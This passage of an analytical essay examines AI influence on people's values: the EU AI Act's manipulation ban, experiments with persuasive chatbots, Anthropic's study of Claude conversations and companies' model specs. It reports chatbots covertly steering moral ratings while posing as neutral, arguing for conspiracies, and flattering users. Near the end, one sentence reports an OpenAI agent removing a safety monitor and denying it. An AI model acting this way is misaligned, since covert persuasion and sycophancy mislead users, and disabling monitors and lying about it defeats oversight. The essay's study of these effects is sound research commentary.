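The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions, which Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, describes as non-binding. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists protecting individual autonomy as a main purpose of the ban. It also says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them carries the law's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's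 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority.

The conditions about technique and impairment make Article 5 partly a process-based test, but the condition about harm concerns the result. Finley's feed would almost certainly be legal, because it shows real videos to someone who knows that an algorithm picks them, and a love of jazz does no significant harm. Even an app that used subliminal messages to make Elsa love jazz might escape the ban if all she did afterwards was buy records. Requiring harm is defensible in a law about what to punish, since we can discount Elsa's enthusiasm without fining anybody. But we can infer little from a company's compliance with Article 5 about whether its users' values are their own.

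Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticized a draft of the law for protecting people's behaviour but overlooking their preferences. They argued that a system might distort what people want now and the harmful behaviour might follow much later, when nobody would connect the two. They proposed also banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. The newest bans in Article 5 don't address preference distortion either. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that they took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

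The criticism is right about the gap. Suppose a town's teenagers learn to despise privacy from ten years of using an app, and at thirty they vote to publish everyone's medical records. They know the facts when they vote, and nobody is deceiving them, so it would be hard to show that anything had impaired their decision.

But adding the word "preferences" to the law would not be enough to deal with the app. A prosecutor would have to show what the teenagers would have come to think without the app, and researchers have tested the best available methods for estimating that mainly on simulated users. If the law kept its harm condition, the court would also have to decide whether losing privacy is a significant harm, which is the question the founders and their great-grandchildren disagree about.

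## Chatbots that change people's moral judgments

Chatbots are easier to study with real people than recommender systems, because an experimenter can write a chatbot's instructions, randomly assign people to different versions, and question them before and after. Users can also answer back, as Habermas thought children must be able to do with their parents, so a change of mind after a conversation with a chatbot might be ordinary persuasion. Three experiments from 2026 measured how these conversations affect people's moral judgments or values, and whether the effects last.

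### A chatbot with a secret aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. Four of the conversations were about the event, and the other four were about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

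Participants did not know that the chatbot had instructions to change their ratings. It tried to make people more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if below 5. The instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It could ask about foreseeable harm or irreversible consequences to make someone stricter, or bring up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure of the situation to make someone more lenient.

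| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say in their abstract that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved slightly further, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant, so the results support only the claim that the shifts lasted.

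Even that is less certain than it looks. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time, and the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some ratings might have moved that way anyway. To check, the researchers looked separately at high and low ratings of events that people had not discussed. These ratings had not moved straight after the neutral conversations, so the immediate effect does seem to come from the chatbot. But two weeks later the high ratings had fallen too, so part of the lasting leniency might have appeared without it. Discussing the same event impartially for five minutes might also have made some people's ratings more moderate, but the experiment did not test this.

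Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence went largely unnoticed. Their evidence is that participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot even when they notice it is trying to persuade them, and the researchers do not report asking participants whether they had noticed anything.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

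Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured something closer to a lasting standard than a rating of one event. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong even if they have good results. The other used utilitarian reasoning, which favors whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

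The scoring method separates concern for results from reluctance to do harm. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a larger benefit. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both concerns favor rejecting the act. If someone rejects the act in 5 of the first ten and 9 of the second ten, their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which reflects how far the benefits swayed them. Their deontological score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83, an estimate of how often they reject harm when the benefits don't determine their answer.

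Right after the discussions, the group with the deontological chatbot had higher deontological scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and the group with the utilitarian chatbot had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.98). The d value is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Two weeks later, the differences were smaller but still clear (d = 0.53 and d = 0.73).

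Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the chatbots' different principles very likely caused these gaps. But this study had no group without a chatbot. Everyone also judged the same dilemmas three times, so some may have remembered their verdict on a particular case without adopting any general principle.

A second study, of 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone, and found similar immediate effects. The researchers also asked participants for their opinions on eleven proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less supportive of nearly every policy. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are anxious not to do wrong prefer to leave things as they are. A conversation about dilemmas may therefore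 affect political opinions, but the researchers measured the scores and the opinions in one session, so they can't be sure that one changed the other.

### A thinking partner with no side to take

The chatbots in the third experiment had instructions to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values.

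The people who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal concerns, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and other people's welfare. Compared with the people who read the summary, they shifted by d = 0.37 to 0.51, depending on the chatbot. Most of the shift came from higher ratings of personal success and status, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

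The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the effect reflects the individualistic outlook that earlier research found in commercial chatbots, but they did not test this.

Since a value is a lasting standard, these people probably kept their values and paid more attention to some of them for a while. This temporary shift still matters if they make an irreversible decision during it. For example, a resident of the town might consult a chatbot on her way to vote on the charter, and her vote would stand even if her usual priorities returned that evening.

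### Warnings about a biased assistant

If chatbots can influence people only in secret, telling people about the influence should weaken it. Research on writing assistants, which suggest how to finish a sentence, partly tests this. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

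Mor Naaman, who worked on that study, and his team later ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its side on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help.

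*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, suggests why. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then focused on whether they agreed with a suggestion, and developed the ideas they accepted. They felt fully in control because they could edit every word. A warning may make such writers more suspicious of a suggestion, but it doesn't supply the ideas they would have had if no suggestion had appeared.

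But warnings may sometimes work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people perceive it as politically biased. A warning's effect may therefore depend on whether people connect it with the particular arguments the chatbot makes.

### Facts and arguments about conspiracies

When an effect survives a warning, people may be unable to resist it, or they may have considered the arguments and found them good. Research on conspiracy beliefs went further in separating these explanations. Earlier studies had found that people believe a conspiracy theory less after describing and defending it to an AI that argues against it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes of this reduction one at a time.

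Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they replaced it with a single message. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This is good evidence that the conversations work mainly by giving people reasons, and that those reasons still persuade people who know the AI's aim. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* supports this, since it found that the chatbots succeeded despite people perceiving them as AI.

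The method can also work soon after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about both events, but the evidence that they affected other conspiracy beliefs one to two months later was only suggestive.

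But a chatbot can also give people reasons for false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and people's belief in them rose. Hearing good evidence also doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations made people less likely to believe false claims but did not give them lasting skill at spotting such claims themselves.

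### Secrecy and reasons in the moral experiments

Teng's chatbot was manipulative by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as hidden influence. It presented itself as neutral and hid its aim, which participants could not easily have discovered. Noggle's account fits less well, because the researchers were not trying to induce what they saw as a mistake. They had no view about how immoral it is to promote a relative and only wanted to change participants' ratings. That indifference is a reason for suspicion, because people who trust an adviser usually assume that the adviser cares whether the advice is right.

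Teng's chatbot gave reasons, and many of them were relevant. Whether the manager's family pressured him, for example, affects how much he is to blame. But the chatbot chose reasons that would move the rating in the direction its instructions required. Lawyers also choose reasons to suit their side, and jurors allow for it because they know which side each lawyer is on. If a participant had first rated the manager 3 instead of 8, the same chatbot would have emphasized the harm to the other employees. As with Rawls's exchanged believers, an observer can therefore learn about the chatbot's instructions from the participant's new rating, but hardly anything about the manager.

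It is also uncertain whether the reasons themselves changed participants' judgments. Unlike Costello and colleagues in their work on conspiracies, Teng and colleagues didn't test a version that pushed people without giving them relevant considerations. Participants may have been responding to a friendly chatbot that kept returning to the same side of the question.

Lyu's chatbots did better on reasons, because each one argued consistently from a serious moral theory. It is less clear how open they were, because the main text of the study doesn't report whether participants knew that their chatbot would always argue from the same theory. A participant who now leans towards utilitarianism would probably lean the other way if she had been randomly assigned the other chatbot. Like Cohen's separated twins, she should be less confident in her view, at least until she has heard the other chatbot's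 arguments.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, nobody was hiding anything, and there was probably no manipulator. The companies may not have known that their chatbots would have this effect, and the researchers learned its size only by comparing groups. But the participants were no better able to notice or correct for the influence than if someone had been manipulating them. Nobody had given them a reason to care more about success, but the conversations seem to have made some considerations more prominent. That can be useful to someone who habitually neglects her own interests and harmful to someone who already thinks of little else.

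### Why a lasting change may not be one's own

Lyu and colleagues take the two-week result as a sign that participants had internalized the chatbots' arguments instead of just going along with them. The persistence counts against politeness as an explanation, since people who only wanted to be agreeable had less reason to stick to their changed judgments when they answered alone. But bad influences can also last. Beth's implanted love of philosophy would easily have survived two weeks, and the anti-Semitism of many Germans born in the 1930s lasted more than half a century.

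Suppose three people each lower their rating of the manager from 8 to 6 after talking to Teng's chatbot, and still choose 6 two weeks later. Mei now thinks that family pressure reduces a person's blame, and would apply this to her own boss. Arun remembers saying 6 and wants to be consistent. Sofia feels that the manager isn't so bad, but can't say where the feeling came from. Their follow-up ratings are the same, but only Mei can answer for her judgment in Westlund's sense.

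If a new judgment fades, that doesn't show whether it was the person's own either. Someone may hear a good argument for giving more to charity, accept it after careful thought, and return to her old habits within a month. Her brief change of mind was more her own than Sofia's lasting one. To tell such cases apart, researchers need to find out what keeps a judgment in place. They could ask people to explain their judgment, present cases that the chatbot never mentioned, and see whether the judgment changes when people learn how they came to hold it.

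### An experiment that would separate persuasion from manipulation

None of the three teams reports measuring people's judgments again after telling them what the chatbot had been doing. Rahman and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study at the end but did not repeat the questionnaire.

The nearest existing test comes from the researchers who used a chatbot to promote conspiracies. When they debriefed participants and corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. That is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of learning the truth about the conspiracy from the effect of learning about the chatbot. The researchers also measured belief after the debriefing only in people whom the chatbot had tried to talk into a conspiracy, so we don't know how a full account of the method would have affected people whom it had talked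 out of one. Moral judgments pose a further difficulty, because there is often no agreed correction to give.

A better experiment would repeat Teng's conversations and then divide the participants at random into four groups:

- The first group learns nothing more.
- The second learns that the chatbot had an aim, which way it pushed, and that it would have pushed the other way if their first rating had been at the other end of the scale.
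- The third hears the considerations that the chatbot left out, but nothing about its aim.
- The fourth gets both the explanation and the missing considerations.

Two weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone to rate the old events and some new ones. They would also ask the people who know about the chatbot whether they are content to have changed their minds in this way.

If the shift disappeared in the second group but not in the first, it would have depended on secrecy, as the fox's opinion of the grapes does on Colburn's account. If it disappeared only in the groups that heard the missing considerations, the main fault would have been a one-sided argument, which an honest chatbot could also make. If the shift persisted in the fourth group as well as the first, and people could explain their new ratings, it would be reasonable to call the result persuasion, even though the researchers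 had deceived them.

Some people might abandon a sensible new judgment just because they resent being tricked. To allow for this, the researchers could give the same debriefing about omitted considerations to people whose chatbot announced its aim from the start. Others might defend a new judgment out of pride. The unfamiliar events help to detect this, because someone who is only defending their judgment of the manager may have nothing to say about a headteacher who favours her nephew.

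Adults could give fairly informative answers in a debriefing, because a five-minute conversation with a chatbot leaves most of their values unchanged. A debriefing would show less about a girl who had talked to the same chatbot since she was three, because she would have learned some of her standards from it. Comparing her with children whose chatbots had different instructions would help, but few parents would let a researcher randomly assign the morality their child grows up with.

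## An AI assistant in daily use and the value judgments it supplies

The chatbots in those experiments discussed only dilemmas that researchers had chosen, for a few minutes at a time. In daily life, people can ask an AI assistant about their own troubles as often as they like. They ask whether they were wrong to shout at a sister, or whether a boyfriend is manipulating them, and some accept the answer without question.

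In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### What the study counted

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
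- the person's value judgments are inauthentic, meaning untrue to the person's own values;
- the person's actions are out of line with those values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a local forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. Or she might know the facts but give in, without noticing, to pressure to rank economic needs above wildlife. Or she might get the facts right and keep her own values, but send the council a comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express her view.

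A transcript rarely reveals what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, or the opportunity a conversation gave for this kind of distortion. For value judgments, they used four ratings:

| Rating | What the conversation looks like |
|---|---|
| None | Claude offers several perspectives and helps the user work out their own values |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks but keeps the final say |
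| Moderate | The user regularly asks Claude for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment, for example by trusting only Claude's ethical guidance |

A severe rating therefore describes how someone used Claude in one conversation. It doesn't show that any of their values changed, and the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

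A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger Claude model rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient check on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every mild conversation as moderate would still pass.

### How often it happened

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The figure for value judgments was lower, but still above one in 10,000. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative assumption, someone would hand over moral judgment in this way in between 10,000 and 76,000 of them.

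Moderate cases were more common, and rates varied widely by subject. Counting all three kinds of potential together, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe, compared with about 5 per cent for society and culture and about 5 per cent for health. The rate for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, was below 1 per cent. An average over all conversations therefore understates the rate among people asking how to live.

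The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and seldom argued with it. The verdicts were most often about other people in the user's life. In some conversations, Claude called a partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side.

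To look for a trend, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took months, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. High-risk subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or the models may have made fewer simple errors, so fewer people complained about errors and personal conversations made up more of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause, and their data couldn't establish one.

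### Regret and approval

The researchers also looked for signs that this potential distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048 per cent of the December conversations they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent that users had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or ex-partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. The researchers found no such cases for value judgments in this sample.

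Regret is an imperfect sign of inauthenticity. Many of these messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and if an ex-partner had replied warmly, the sender might never have felt that the message wasn't really theirs. Regret also depends on having values that the influence didn't change, so someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret. The lack of cases of regret over value judgments is therefore weak evidence that no values changed.

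Approval is even less reliable. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, of all three kinds, than to conversations in general. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs also got higher ratings than average. Those with signs of inauthentic actions or value judgments got much lower ones, but partly because the software often detected those distortions by the user's regret.

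A thumbs up might mean Claude helped with a hard problem, or that the user enjoyed being told they were right. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. But the ratings show that people can approve of a conversation that misled them, so approval right afterwards can't show that a process was sound. Disapproval is more informative, as it was with Augustine's converts.

Approval can also influence how assistants behave later, because companies train them partly with *preference models*, which predict which replies people will prefer. The researchers had one such model choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 made-up prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgment. Its choices hardly changed the share of replies that did take over, so this model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

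It would be more informative to ask people a month later, when they know how things turned out, and to show them another reply that left the decision to them.

### Whether there are authentic values to discover

The part of the definition about value judgments assumes that people have authentic values that a judgment can depart from. Sharma and colleagues describe values as deep guiding principles and as "something that each person must discover for themselves". They conclude that an assistant risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even if the substitution is well meant.

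But some values don't exist until a person forms them. Daniel built up his love of jazz by listening to it. Ines had no opinion about public medical records until she heard three arguments, and their order determined what she came to think. If she had asked an assistant on the first evening, its answer could not have contradicted her opinion, because she didn't have one. The conversation might still have been a bad way to form one, for example if the assistant had given her one argument without indicating that there were others.

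The values people discover in themselves may come from someone who mistreated them. Suppose Lata, whose family taught her that widows deserve less food, asks an assistant whether it is selfish to want a second meal. If the assistant only helps her clarify her own values, she may conclude that she values restraint. Telling her plainly that she deserves as much food as anyone else would be acting as an arbiter of right and wrong, which the study counts towards a worse rating. Most people would probably still prefer the plain answer, so they must care about the content of the advice as well as whose judgment it expresses.

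A weaker version of the assumption is more plausible. Most adults have some long-standing commitments, whatever their origin. If a man has valued loyalty for thirty years and drops his oldest friend because an assistant called the friend toxic, he has acted against his values. We can say this without believing that he has a hidden true self.

### Choosing an adviser well

People took moral advice from priests, grandmothers and newspaper columnists long before chatbots existed. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't disempowering in itself. They point out that patients depend heavily on doctors, and that because this dependence can be dangerous, doctors are trained in ethics and expected to respect patients' autonomy.

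A stronger case for deference is that of a woman who converts to Judaism. She might ask her rabbi hundreds of questions about how to live and tell him that she trusts only his ethical guidance. If she said this to Claude, the study's software would probably rate the conversation severe. But she studied the tradition before she joined it, she can ask the rabbi for his reasons, and he knows her well enough to notice if a rule is making her miserable. In Garnett's terms, she has autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy, and it may suit her very well.

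Her choice is sensible largely because the rabbi is willing to disagree with her. The study gives some reason to doubt that AI assistants are willing to disagree with their users. When Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, it was most often by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought. Someone who defers to such an adviser mostly becomes more confident in the opinion they already had.

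Users of AI assistants can also find it harder to get an independent second opinion. In some severe conversations, users who believed they were divine or cosmic beings cited agreement from other AI platforms as confirmation. If companies train their assistants in similar ways, those assistants may agree for the same bad reason. A popular assistant may also repeat the same mistake to millions of people, whereas a rabbi's mistakes affect one congregation.

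### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Both companies use these documents in training.

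In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith rule out techniques that exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. This is the test of absence of manipulation, in a form close to Mele's. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left such principles unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

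A promise about how people may use a model doesn't obviously cover ordinary replies that gradually and unintentionally shift users' priorities. Another rule helps with this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't infer one from what the person seems to want to hear. This rule mainly helps meet the test of good information.

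Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test is close to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but it would not cover influence that nobody has noticed, such as the shift towards personal success that Rahman and colleagues found.

OpenAI has a more specific rule about personalization, also aimed at hidden influence. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT teams, explains that a model should answer fully and accurately when users ask how it used their earlier conversations. Users should never have to wonder whether personalization made an answer worse.

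In its discussion of independent judgment, Anthropic's constitution accepts forms of reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The usual weakness of this test of reflective endorsement is that years of reliance may affect how the person reflects.

OpenAI is more worried about a model that acts on its own theory of what people want, and in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides" this. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. So OpenAI also relies on reflective endorsement, but requires the actual person to do the reflecting. Yudkowsky set a similar limit when he said that nobody should claim to carry out Fred's volition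 over Fred's protests.

One of OpenAI's examples concerns the power to slow or reverse a change. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes it, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI considers it wrong either to place the order immediately or to refuse outright. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. That gives the user a chance to stop but leaves the final decision to their present self, whereas Odysseus had his crew keep him tied up even if he asked to be released.

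### Whether outsiders can check

Both companies admit that their models fall short of these standards. Anthropic warned in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Outsiders can test some of the rules. To check for objectivity, they could pose as two users with opposite politics, ask the same question, and see whether each answer leans towards the user's side. To check the rule about personalization, they could ask a question with the assistant's memory switched on, then again with it off.

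KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalized an answer, since the Spec requires an honest explanation. But the explanation would be weak evidence. An article in Lawfare about Anthropic's constitution warns that a model's account of its own reasoning can't be trusted. Constantin also reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Outsiders can often check what an assistant's reply contains, but it is much harder for them to learn how assistants affect real users, including whether users would, on reflection, endorse how they rely on them. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others could compare different companies' assistants, but anyone repeating the study would need a company's transcripts. They would also need to follow the same users for years to find out whether those users' values had changed.

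### A generation that grew up with assistants

The people who wrote "it wasn't me" could compare Claude's messages with how they would have written to their families themselves. Noor, one of the town's great-grandchildren, has talked to an assistant since she was three. When she is sixteen, it drafts an apology to a friend for her. She learned how to apologize from the assistant, so the draft sounds just like her, and she has no separate intuition she could later wish she had followed.

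If the study's software analyzed Noor's conversations, it would probably detect no regret. The measured rate of distortion could therefore fall towards zero as assistants became more influential.

The companies' rules would also protect Noor less than they protect an adult today. An assistant that helps her clarify her own values may mostly be reminding her of what it taught her. Its memory might contain everything she has said about right and wrong since she was small, but she was already talking to an assistant then, so that record couldn't serve as a baseline. The influence on her would also have changed over time. 日本時事新聞 counts eight versions of OpenAI's Model Spec between May 2024 and October 2026, a much shorter period than a childhood.

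The town would have to start the record before assistants became universal, because nobody could reconstruct it afterwards. It could ask residents what they think about privacy, forgiveness and duties to parents, record their reasons, and put the same questions to every later class of school leavers. This would show how values had changed, but not how much of the change was due to assistants, because much else would have changed too.

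Comparing children who grew up with different assistants would help a little, though parents might have chosen assistants that shared their own views. And if every assistant dismissed privacy, the comparison would not reveal the effect they had in common.

Nobody can know what Noor would have thought without her assistant, but the town could still find out useful things about her. Her teachers could ask her to make the best case against her own view of privacy, then to decide unfamiliar cases without help. They could also find out whether she has ever rejected the assistant's advice on something that mattered to her, and whether she knows an adult who often disagrees with the assistant. If she can't say whether she was wrong to shout at a friend until she has asked it, the town has good reason to worry about her judgment.
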